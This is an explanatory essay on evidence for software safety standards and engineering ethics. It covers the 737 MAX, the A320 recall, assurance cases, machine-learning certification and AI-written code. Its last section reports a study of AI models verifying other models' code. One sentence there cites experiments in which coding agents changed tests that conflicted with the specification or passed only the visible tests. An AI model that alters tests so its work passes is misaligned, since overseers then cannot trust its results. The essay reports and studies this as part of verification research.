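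Each participant then considered 11 scenarios and chose one of two actions or "unsure". In one scenario, they could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office to finish the work. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in any scenario, for students or professionals. The result was the same when they counted only students in the code group who had opened the full code or stayed on the background page for at least 30 seconds.

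In one scenario, which resembled the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questionnaire had been willing to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students (p = .013, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large).

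McNamara and colleagues suggest that news stories might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. This is plausible, because an engineer who knows that Volkswagen's software cost the company billions can picture the consequences. But the researchers did not choose at random which students knew the story. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, and those who recognised the case may have known which answer looked right.

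The main result has limits too. With about 50 professionals in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large effect, very roughly a shift of 25 to 30 percentage points in a given scenario. The control group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a written code with a general appeal to ethics. Participants chose between only two actions and reported what they would do in an imaginary job, without pressure from a manager or deadline. The study did not test the software engineering code, whose clauses are more specific to the work.

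Research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others that found no significant effect. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño combined earlier studies in 2010 and found that the existence of a code had no detectable effect once they controlled for other features of the workplace, but that enforcing a code did reduce unethical choices. This is discouraging for software engineers, whose code has little enforcement behind it.

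More recent evidence suggests that a personal promise can help. Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested 21 honesty oaths on more than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States, in a game where players could gain money by evading tax. Ten of the oaths significantly improved compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. An experiment as small as McNamara's would probably have missed effects of that size. However, the players took their oath just before deciding, whereas an engineer may have read a code of ethics years before.

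The drafters also wrote in the preamble that engineers and whole teams could appeal to the code when asked to do something improper, but none of these experiments tested that use. An engineer who has decided not to sign a report may find it easier to tell a manager that the profession forbids it than to cite a personal scruple. The Volkswagen engineers who objected had evidently recognised the problem but needed support for the next step. A questionnaire that people answer alone cannot show whether a code provides that support.

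Much of the case for codes of ethics rests on decisions that leave no record, such as a tester's choice whether to report a valve that closed late once in 50 runs. A company can require problem reports, train the tester and protect those who speak up, but only the tester knows there is something to report. Codes of ethics address that decision directly. The evidence that they change what people decide is weak, but the standards depend on people making such decisions honestly.

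## What accidents and studies show about whether the standards work

Supporters of DO-178C usually point to aviation's safety record. Levy and Perl repeat the common claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. The claim is roughly true, but it covers only crashes that investigators attribute to malfunctioning software. It leaves out accidents in which the software followed a bad requirement, and failures that the crew survived.

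### What the crash count leaves out

In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 overran a wet runway in Warsaw, and two people died. The aircraft's braking logic kept the spoilers and thrust reversers from deploying until the wheels carried enough weight or turned fast enough, about nine seconds after the first wheel touched down. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but the braking logic also contributed. It had worked as specified, so the accident doesn't count as a software failure.

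In 2008 a Qantas A330 pitched down twice over Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one unit had sent sensor data with false spikes, and that the flight control computers could not handle two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The pilots landed safely, so this accident does not count either.

Other faults have come to light before they hurt anyone. In 2015 the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its AC power if its generator control units ran for 248 days without a restart, because a software counter would overflow. The figure matches a counter that records hundredths of a second and can hold values up to 2³¹:

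2³¹ / (100 × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 248.6 days

In September 2026, CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reported that a fault could disengage the automated flight guidance during an aborted landing.

The record is still impressive. If airliners had flown a billion hours without a crash caused by malfunctioning software, engineers could use their calculation for failure-free tests to conclude with 99% confidence that the average rate of such crashes was below 4.6 per billion hours. That would be good evidence that the whole system of aviation safety works, but much weaker evidence about the next new program, which may do things that no earlier program did.

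The record also does not show which requirements produced it, because there is no similar fleet whose developers skipped MC/DC or independent reviews. The record could look the same even if one expensive objective contributed nothing.

### The 737 MAX: unsafe requirements

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

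Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds after flight tests showed unacceptable behaviour near the stall. At low speed, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times the original limit, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

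On the Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS received a high angle-of-attack reading and commanded the nose down, as its requirements specified. Investigators did not trace the commands to a coding error, and the software would have passed a test derived from those requirements.

The requirements rested on an assessment that underestimated the danger. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two categories below catastrophic. For less common flight conditions, Boeing used the next category, hazardous, which has a probability limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, explains how Boeing met that limit. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing multiplied the probability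 of the failure by 10⁻³, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions. The failure itself could then be far more frequent:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

JATR objected that the 10⁻³ figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. Boeing's classification of the condition mattered even more than the calculation. If Boeing had classified it as catastrophic, the FAA's ban on single failures with catastrophic results would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor.

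Boeing classified the hazard as it did because it expected pilots to deal with it. It assumed they would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. At MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees by then. After ten seconds it would have moved the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing also assumed pilots would return the aircraft to a trimmed state after each activation, and concluded that several activations were no worse than one.

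The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alerts that a false angle-of-attack reading can set off. In the accidents, the pilots had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed readings as well as MCAS. There had been a warning in 2012, when a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*.

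The safety analysis also fell behind the design. Boeing analysed revision C of the MCAS requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and Boeing certified the aircraft with revision E. JATR found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after revision C, because Boeing considered high speed the critical case. A separate analysis of combined failures had already covered what Boeing regarded as the worst case, in which one angle-of-attack sensor fails and the other gives a false reading. Boeing rated that case catastrophic, saw no need to update the analysis for MCAS, and did not examine a false reading from one sensor alone.

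Boeing had agreed to meet the objectives of ARP4754A, the guide to aircraft and system development, but JATR found many instances where its process did not meet them. Some requirements were not traceable. Boeing's engineers recorded assumptions in separate "coordination sheets", where people checking the system requirements could not readily see them. An auditor could therefore follow the links from a requirement to its test without seeing the four-second assumption.

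The software for one alert on the 737 MAX did fail to meet its requirements. The alert should have told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and decided that it did not affect safety. Indonesia's accident investigators later listed the missing alert as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash, because it could have helped mechanics identify the faulty sensor after the previous flight. The claim that certified software has never caused a crash is therefore true only if contributing factors don't count as causes.

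The FAA's review of the aircraft (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount it moved the stabiliser among the safety issues. Boeing had to change the requirements to make MCAS safe. The revised version compares both sensors, acts only once for each rise in the angle of attack, and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it.

### What the FAA knew and how the prosecutions ended

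The FAA initially kept responsibility for the system safety documents that covered MCAS, then delegated it to a unit within Boeing. JATR counted about 1,500 people in that unit and 45, including 24 engineers, in the FAA office that oversaw it. The FAA office had only two technical staff for each Boeing programme, and some of them were new to the work.

More staff would not have solved the whole problem, because the documents Boeing submitted did not clearly describe MCAS. Many were revisions of documents for the previous 737. Details of MCAS were scattered among them, and some did not mention that it had been extended to low speeds. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new or novel, partly because a military tanker already had a version. JATR disagreed, and believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees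 who made findings for the FAA.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep MCAS out of pilots' training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. During certification, Boeing removed MCAS from the draft crew manual. As a result, the FAA group that decided on training did not fully understand what MCAS did.

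In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and prosecutors deferred a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. They charged only one person, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

The case against Boeing reopened after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the department instead agreed not to prosecute in return for payments and investments of about $1.1 billion. O'Connor criticised the new agreement but dismissed the case in November 2025, and relatives of the victims challenged the dismissal in an appeals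 court.

The jury that acquitted Forkner had to decide whether prosecutors had proved that he committed fraud, so its verdict does not show that the FAA was properly informed. JATR examined what the documents contained, and some of the failures it found, such as scattered descriptions and an outdated analysis, could have occurred without dishonesty.

### The A320 recall

Airbus had to withdraw flight control software from thousands of aircraft in November 2025. The recall followed an incident on 30 October, when a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the NTSB's records, the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries. The French investigators' report, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*,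 states that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened as control passed from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another.

Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) describes the suspected mechanism as a single event upset, in which an energetic particle flips a bit in a computer's memory or processor. Airbus had identified L104, a recent software release for the ELAC flight-control computer, as vulnerable. The update was meant to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

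EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight with passengers. The order covered some 6,000 aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Within days, fewer than 100 still needed the work, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. Rapid response is part of the reason for aviation's good record, but has little to do with the objectives of DO-178C.

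The cause remains unsettled. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July, replaced the emergency order but still called the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB was still investigating as of its latest published account. EASA warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure.

In the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, Ladkin (2025) was puzzled that the emergency order referred to replacing or modifying the computer rather than just reinstalling the old software. He suggested that the newer hardware might be more vulnerable, or that the new program might take an action that depended on data a particle could corrupt. Another engineer in the discussion guessed that the developers had added a function without protecting its data. Known protections include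 error-detecting codes and storing important values three times.

If that guess is right, the developers may have missed a requirement for protection or failed to implement one. Missing a requirement would resemble the problem with MCAS, while not implementing one would be a more direct failure of verification. Either way, the vulnerability got through certification, and the crash count does not include it.

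### Industrial control systems

IEC 61508 has no comparable record. Its safety functions run in many kinds of plants and machines, and nobody keeps a worldwide count of their operating hours and failures. *Out of Control*, a British study first published in 1995, before the standard, provides some of the best evidence about which mistakes the standard should prevent. In it, HSE analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and assigned each a primary cause.

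| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

The sample is so small that, even if HSE had chosen the incidents at random, which it did not, the true share of incidents attributed to specification could plausibly lie between about 27% and 61%. Many incidents also have several causes, so another analyst might have classified some differently. The incidents involved control systems in general, not just software.

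The study supports IEC 61508's coverage of the whole life cycle, from hazard analysis to later changes. It offers less support for the standard's many tables of techniques for design, coding and testing, since only five of the incidents arose mainly in design and implementation. Because the incidents predate IEC 61508, the study cannot show whether the standard has reduced such mistakes.

In 2017, attackers compromised Triconex safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, although an independent body had certified the controllers as suitable for SIL 3 functions. The attackers reached them through the plant's network and installed malicious software, now known as Triton, that could have let them disable the protection. They exploited a flaw in the controllers' software, and someone had left a physical key switch in the position that allowed reprogramming.

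The plant shut down twice, and nobody was hurt. In one shutdown, the controller's redundant processors detected a mismatch and moved the plant to a safe state, so part of the safety design worked even though security failed. The certificate was evidence about accidental faults in the controller and did not cover how the plant protected it from intruders. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 calls for an analysis of security threats if the hazard analysis identifies malicious action as reasonably foreseeable, which helps only if the analysts foresee such action.

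### Attempts to measure the effect

One of the few direct comparisons of DO-178's levels comes from the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Its software had been developed to DO-178B, but Britain's Ministry of Defence wanted an independent check before accepting it, so analysts examined the code without running it. *Air Vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) reports that even level A software contained anomalies, a small percentage of which could affect safety. It reports no discernible difference in this respect between levels A and B.

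This finding weakens the case that more objectives produce safer code, since level A's extra checks should leave fewer mistakes. But the programs differed in purpose, supplier and programming language. Level A programs may also have been harder to write, so without the extra checks they might have had more anomalies than the level B programs. The choice of language seemed to matter more than the level. Programs in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for mathematical analysis, did best.

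In 2007 a committee of the US National Academies reported in *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?*, edited by Jackson, Thomas and Millett, that there was too little data on software failures and the effectiveness of different development methods to settle which methods work. It recommended that developers state explicitly which properties their system must have, provide evidence for them, and use people with the expertise to judge that evidence. It also thought that demanding processes might help indirectly by encouraging a culture that takes safety seriously. If so, meeting an objective could be useful even if it uncovered few bugs, but a company that followed the process cynically would gain much less.

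Graydon and Holloway (2015) argue that relying on a safety standard without knowing whether it works is itself an experiment, and that nobody learns from it without a plan to collect data. Their NASA report, *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, covers a workshop about testing such standards.

A trial comparing accident or failure rates would be enormous. Suppose software developed under DO-178C fails dangerously once in 10 million hours, close to Rushby's rough estimate, and software developed under a cheaper standard fails twice as often. Researchers would need about 235 million flight hours under each standard for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No authority would allow airlines to carry passengers on the cheaper software for the sake of a trial.

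Narrower questions about the standards are easier to test. Researchers could give several assessors the same set of records, some with planted defects, and check whether they reach the same conclusions. They could also randomly assign teams to review requirements with or without a particular checklist. Such experiments could show that the work done to meet an objective rarely uncovers a problem, or that assessors disagree about whether a developer has met it, though they would not show how many lives a standard saves.

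*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) records where engineers found faults in a system that tells a ship's crew when helicopters can safely land. The project followed a British military standard at SIL 4. Proofs about the specification found 16% of the faults with about 2.5% of the project's effort, while unit testing found about the same share with 25% of the effort.

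Proof therefore found about ten times as many faults per hour as testing on this project. The comparison favours proof, however, because testing came later and could find only the faults that the proofs and reviews had missed. The company, Praxis, also specialised in formal methods, so another team might need much longer to write the proofs. Even so, counting test cases seems a poor way to judge how well a developer has spent its money.

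There is no equally good figure for the cost of DO-178C as a whole. Measuring it would require similar programs developed with and without the standard, but companies rarely publish their costs and could not sell a program developed without the standard for an airliner. Adding up the available data on particular activities, such as Dupuy and Leveson's figures for coverage, would not give the overall cost.

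### Prescriptive standards and assurance cases

The thin evidence has contributed to a long dispute about what regulators should ask for. Prescriptive standards list the results developers must produce or the methods they must use. Under the main alternative, developers present an assurance case for their particular system.

Supporters of assurance cases argue that no list of requirements can cover every design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) similarly warned after the 737 MAX accidents that compliance with every applicable rule does not necessarily ensure safety as systems become more complex. In an assurance case for MCAS, Boeing would have had to explain why one sensor was enough. Its answer would have relied on the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds, and a reviewer could then have asked for evidence of this under realistic conditions.

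Defenders of prescriptive standards reply that a company can make a bad argument sound convincing. Boeing's engineers believed their assumptions about pilots, and might have written them into an assurance case just as confidently. In her 2011 paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Nancy Leveson warns of confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. A fixed list of requirements at least makes a developer do some work that does not suit its argument.

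The Nimrod accident is the strongest evidence for this worry. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking or overflowing fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared with involvement from the Ministry of Defence and QinetiQ, should have identified the danger.

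In his 2009 official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that people had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after some 30 years of flying. That assumption made them less likely to notice the hazard that later caused an accident.

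Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people who operate the equipment do more of the work. A widely used British definition requires a safety case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid, but Holloway and Graydon leave these words out of their own definition because a safety case may turn out to be none of these things. If the definition included them, a company that submitted a document as a safety case would seem to have established its quality before anyone had evaluated it.

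Research has not settled whether assurance cases work better. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) surveyed more than 50 sources for NASA and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* lists seven claimed benefits, with the evidence for and against each. Much of the support came from experience and expert opinion rather than controlled comparisons. Experience and expert opinion are also the main support for DO-178C and IEC 61508, although DO-178C has a longer and more visible record.

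Some researchers hoped to make assurance cases easier to judge by calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such methods in 2017 and found that each could give implausible results. In some cases, strong evidence for most of an argument could hide a serious gap elsewhere. A regulator who relied on the final number would face the same problem as with the Nimrod safety case, which looked finished while important hazards remained unresolved.

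Prescriptive standards and safety arguments can work together. In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification*, Hawkins, Habli and colleagues (2013) applied both to the software of an aircraft's braking system. They concluded that an argument is useful even when developers follow a prescriptive standard, because it explains how the required evidence supports safety. For an established technology, combining the two seems most sensible. Developers would keep the reviews and tests that decades of experience support, and would also have to write down the assumptions that connect them to the safety of the aircraft. For MCAS, reviewers would then have seen the assumed four-second reaction time, though they would still have needed the time, information and independence to challenge it.

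## Machine learning and AI-written code

DO-178C and IEC 61508 both assume that people write down what software should do and then write code that does it. Much of this is missing with a trained model, which learns its behaviour from examples. AI coding assistants cause a different problem. They produce ordinary code that engineers can trace and test, but the same assistant may also write the tests and review the result.

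### A neural network that advises pilots

Collins Aerospace has developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs far more computing. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, use the network as an example of how the FAA handles such software.

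A neural network turns its inputs into an output mainly through multiplication and addition. Suppose one small part of the altitude network computed this, with invented numbers:

score = 0.6 × tailwind − 0.4 × aircraft weight

A training program, not an engineer, chose 0.6 and 0.4. It adjusted these numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs were close to the right answers for a large set of example flights, so there is no low-level requirement to trace them to. If training had produced +0.4 instead of −0.4, the computer would still run the same lines of code. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can achieve 100% structural coverage of a neural network, so a coverage report would not reveal the wrong sign.

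A neural network's training data serve as part of its specification. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), describes the consequences. If the data contain no flights in very strong winds, the network cannot learn what to recommend in those conditions, but it will still recommend something. Wrong labels are also a major cause of errors.

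Corrections to a trained model are also harder to isolate. Engineers usually design each protection in ordinary software so they can test it separately, but training examples added to deal with one danger can weaken a model's protection against another. If developers added more flights in icy conditions to the training data, they would have to check again that the network still gave good advice in strong winds.

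The altitude network is a fairly easy case. The conventional algorithm could in principle supply the right answer for any test flight. Engineers training a network to find runways in camera images would have no such algorithm, and people would probably have to label the images. Collins also chose an advisory function at level D, where DO-178C requires neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage, so the project avoided the objectives that are hardest to meet with a neural network.

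### What aviation would require instead

SAE and EUROCAE began by analysing the gaps. Their 2021 statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. EASA's main answer is "learning assurance", which is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. For the altitude network, it would go roughly like this:

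1. **Operating conditions.** Engineers define the aircraft, weights, altitudes and weather for which the network must work.
2. **Data.** They collect examples that represent those conditions, check their accuracy and completeness, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
3. **Training.** They record each step from the raw data to the finished model, so that they can trace an error back to its source.
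4. **Verification.** They measure performance on data that played no part in training, and estimate how much worse the network could do on new flights.
5. **Installation.** They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.

An auditor could inspect records of all this, just as with DO-178C. But these records trace data to a version of the model, rather than a requirement to the code that satisfies it. An auditor could learn from them which flights the developers used for training without learning why the network recommended 37,000 feet on a particular day. EASA therefore also expects developers to give engineers and pilots suitable explanations of a model's outputs, and to add other safety measures where they cannot fully explain how it works.

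According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept machine learning only in software below levels A and B, and only if training finishes before the system enters service. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (where a system learns by trial and error) and operations with no human user present. Comments closed on 12 August.

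The FAA has started from individual projects. In its 2024 roadmap, it favours using existing methods where they work and starting with low-risk uses. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. The first approvals will cover only fixed models. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because the people who design and develop it must remain accountable.

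For the altitude network, Collins gave the FAA a description of the design and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The two then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance and recorded this in an issue paper, a document for resolving novel questions on a particular project. The agreement covers several of the FAA's equipment standards but does not settle what a more critical system would need.

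SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a common standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It treats a model and the processing of its inputs and outputs as one unit, the "machine learning constituent", with objectives of its own. DO-178C still applies to the code that runs the model. The committee said in a presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), that the first issue would cover only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and nothing above level C. It would therefore exclude the level A runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied for the FAA.

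The standard is late. The committee received about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, later gave a target of 31 December 2026. The page still listed the document as a draft, with supporting reports due in mid-2027.

EASA is concerned that the standard will arrive too late for its own rules. The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics and then show that the installed system meets them. These characteristics include the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

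Testing the finished model again raises the problem of test length. Showing with 99% confidence that it meets the limit for a major failure condition would take about 460,000 representative hours without bad advice, which simulation could probably supply if it were realistic enough. No practical test could be long enough to show that it meets the limit for a catastrophic condition. Developers of conventional level A software offer design evidence instead, but a trained network has much less of it. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

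### Three technology classes for industry

ISO/IEC TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes by whether developers can show that it has the properties needed for safety. The last column gives the position in the 2025 draft of IEC 61508 Part 1, third edition, as described by IEC.

| Class | Meaning | Position in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| I | Developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards | Covered |
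| II | Existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can establish the necessary properties | Covered together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | No known methods can establish the necessary properties | Not covered, although a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs it |

One system can contain components of different classes. The program that carries out a network's multiplications is usually class I, because engineers can review it like any other code. The trained network is more likely to be class II or III. A simple formula can be class I if an engineer has set its few numbers by hand.

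The technical report also grades how closely the AI is involved in safety. At the highest level, the AI can make decisions within the safety function, such as when to close the feed valve on the pressure vessel. At a lower level, it affects the safety function only indirectly. For example, if an AI system controlled the reactor's normal operation and caused ten times as many dangerous pressure rises, the shutdown function in the earlier example with a relief valve would need SIL 3 instead of SIL 2, even though it contained no AI.

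The final wording of IEC 61508's third edition is not yet public. IEC's summary of the final draft mentions technology classes in the scope and refers to external guidance, but does not repeat the condition for class II. The 2025 draft of Part 3 was less clear than Part 1. One item in the scope IEC published says that the part applies to class I, then lists classes II and III without saying whether it applies to them. According to IEC, the final draft of Part 3 has a separate annex for guidance on data-driven systems.

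Developers of class II systems will also need ISO/IEC TS 22440, which has been slow to appear. Part 1 will contain the requirements, and Part 3 will contain examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when voting on it closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, assessors may have to judge class II systems without the specification that edition relies on.

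The planned change for railways is smaller. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the software standard EN 50716, mainly adds clarification and guidance on machine learning. CENELEC plans to publish the amendment in April 2027.

### When AI writes ordinary code

The existing rules cover AI-written code better than they cover trained models. DO-178C's objectives apply to code whether a person or an AI wrote it. If an AI assistant wrote the drone's altitude comparison, engineers could still trace it to a requirement, review it and measure its MC/DC. The developer can either verify all of the assistant's output or qualify the assistant as a tool.

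Qualifying a language model looks impractical at the higher levels. For level A software, the model would need qualification at the strictest level, TQL-1. Its developer would have to supply evidence about the model's requirements and design, which a language model lacks for the same reasons as the altitude network. A new version of the model would also require assessing the effects of the change.

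Verifying the output is therefore the realistic option, and EASA has taken a similar position. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA says that AI tools may not need qualification if their output is "fully and independently verified". If a company relies on the output in safety-related work without such checks, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

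Full verification covers more than running tests. If the drone's requirements didn't specify which of two threats to deal with first, an AI assistant might choose the nearer aircraft, and the developers would have to send that choice to the safety assessors as a derived requirement. A programmer who made the choice may remember it, but when an AI wrote the code, a reviewer has to find it, even if the code is neat and passes every test.

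Another difficulty is that coding agents, which write, run and repair programs with little supervision, can produce code faster than people can read it. A company that wants to use one on level A software must find more reviewers or limit how much code the agent writes. Otherwise the reviews will become superficial, even though the forms look the same as before.

Under IEC 61508, an assistant that writes code for the product is a T3 tool, and one that only writes tests is a T2 tool. The first part of TS 22440 will also cover AI that people use to "design, develop and verify" safety functions, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The classification table in TR 5469 is stricter than EASA's position. Taken literally, it offers no accepted way to use a class III model, even one that only helps with development. If assessors put language models in that class, developers would need to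 argue that the tool's class doesn't matter if its output is checked.

### Whether one model can check another

Suppose one AI model writes the drone's code and another reviews it. Under DO-178C, the second model could replace an independent reviewer if its check were equivalent to the reviewer's. It would need to be qualified like any other tool whose output nobody checks, though normally only to TQL-5. It could not be the independent assessor that IEC 61508 requires, but a human assessor could use it.

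Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested how much an independent check by a model adds. They used three small web-style services written in Python: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. Each had a specification of ten requirements. Sion and April wrote the first service, and two AI models that took no other part in the experiment wrote the other two.

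In each run, a builder model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a program and its own tests from the specification and a few sample tests. A verifier then wrote more tests in a fresh context, without seeing the builder's conversation or tests. Some verifiers saw only the specification, some also saw the program, and some wrote tests from the specification before seeing the program. The researchers counted how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected and averaged the counts over five runs.

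| Who wrote the tests | What they worked from | Faults detected | Tests that wrongly rejected correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, sample tests and its own program | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and program | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification first, then program | 95.4% | 0.7% |
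| Another company's model (GPT-5.5) | Specification first, then program | 85.1% | 2.3% |

Sion and April registered their two main comparisons in advance. The best same-model verifier did better than the builder's tests on 11 faults, worse on one and the same on 34 (p = 0.006). The builder had typically programmed a subtle rule correctly but never tested it. For example, in the payments service, a key that prevents double payment belongs to the user, not to one login session. The builder's tests missed every planted fault in this rule and a similar one, while the verifier caught them in six of ten attempts.

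This supports the old advice that programmers should not be the only people to test their own work. But the verifier had advantages besides independence. It used tens of thousands of extra tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The verifiers that saw the program also received altered versions of it that their tests had failed to catch, so that they could write better tests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra tokens and feedback. An experiment that gave the builder the same token budget and feedback would help separate their effect from that of independence.

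The study cannot show whether two copies of a model would misread a requirement in the same way, which is the most important question about independence. The builder's programs passed all the hidden tests in all 15 runs, so there was no misreading that a second copy could have repeated. Sion and April cite other experiments on larger or contradictory tasks, in which agents passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, or changed the tests when these conflicted with the specification. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs is another reason for caution.

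The result for the other company's model shows that a company cannot assume a different supplier makes a check stronger. It does not show that using different models is useless, because it covers only one pair, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task or done less processing. GPT-5.5 used about 70,000 tokens per run, compared with 126,000 for the same-model verifier.

A mistake in the researchers' test program also caused it to run some tests without their inputs, so those tests failed on every program, including correct ones. This accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that at first looked invalid. Even with the mistake corrected, a rule that blocked release whenever any test failed would have stopped a correct program in 8 of 15 runs with the best verifier, so a human would have to sort out which failures were real.

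Verifiers that began with the specification were also good at finding gaps in it, raising at least one open question in 91% of runs, such as whether an empty payment key was valid. This may be the most useful result for safety software, because DO-178C and IEC 61508 both depend on requirements that come from people. An AI reviewer that asked which of two threats the drone should avoid first would have found the problem before anyone wrote code, and an engineer could have checked the answer without trusting the model.

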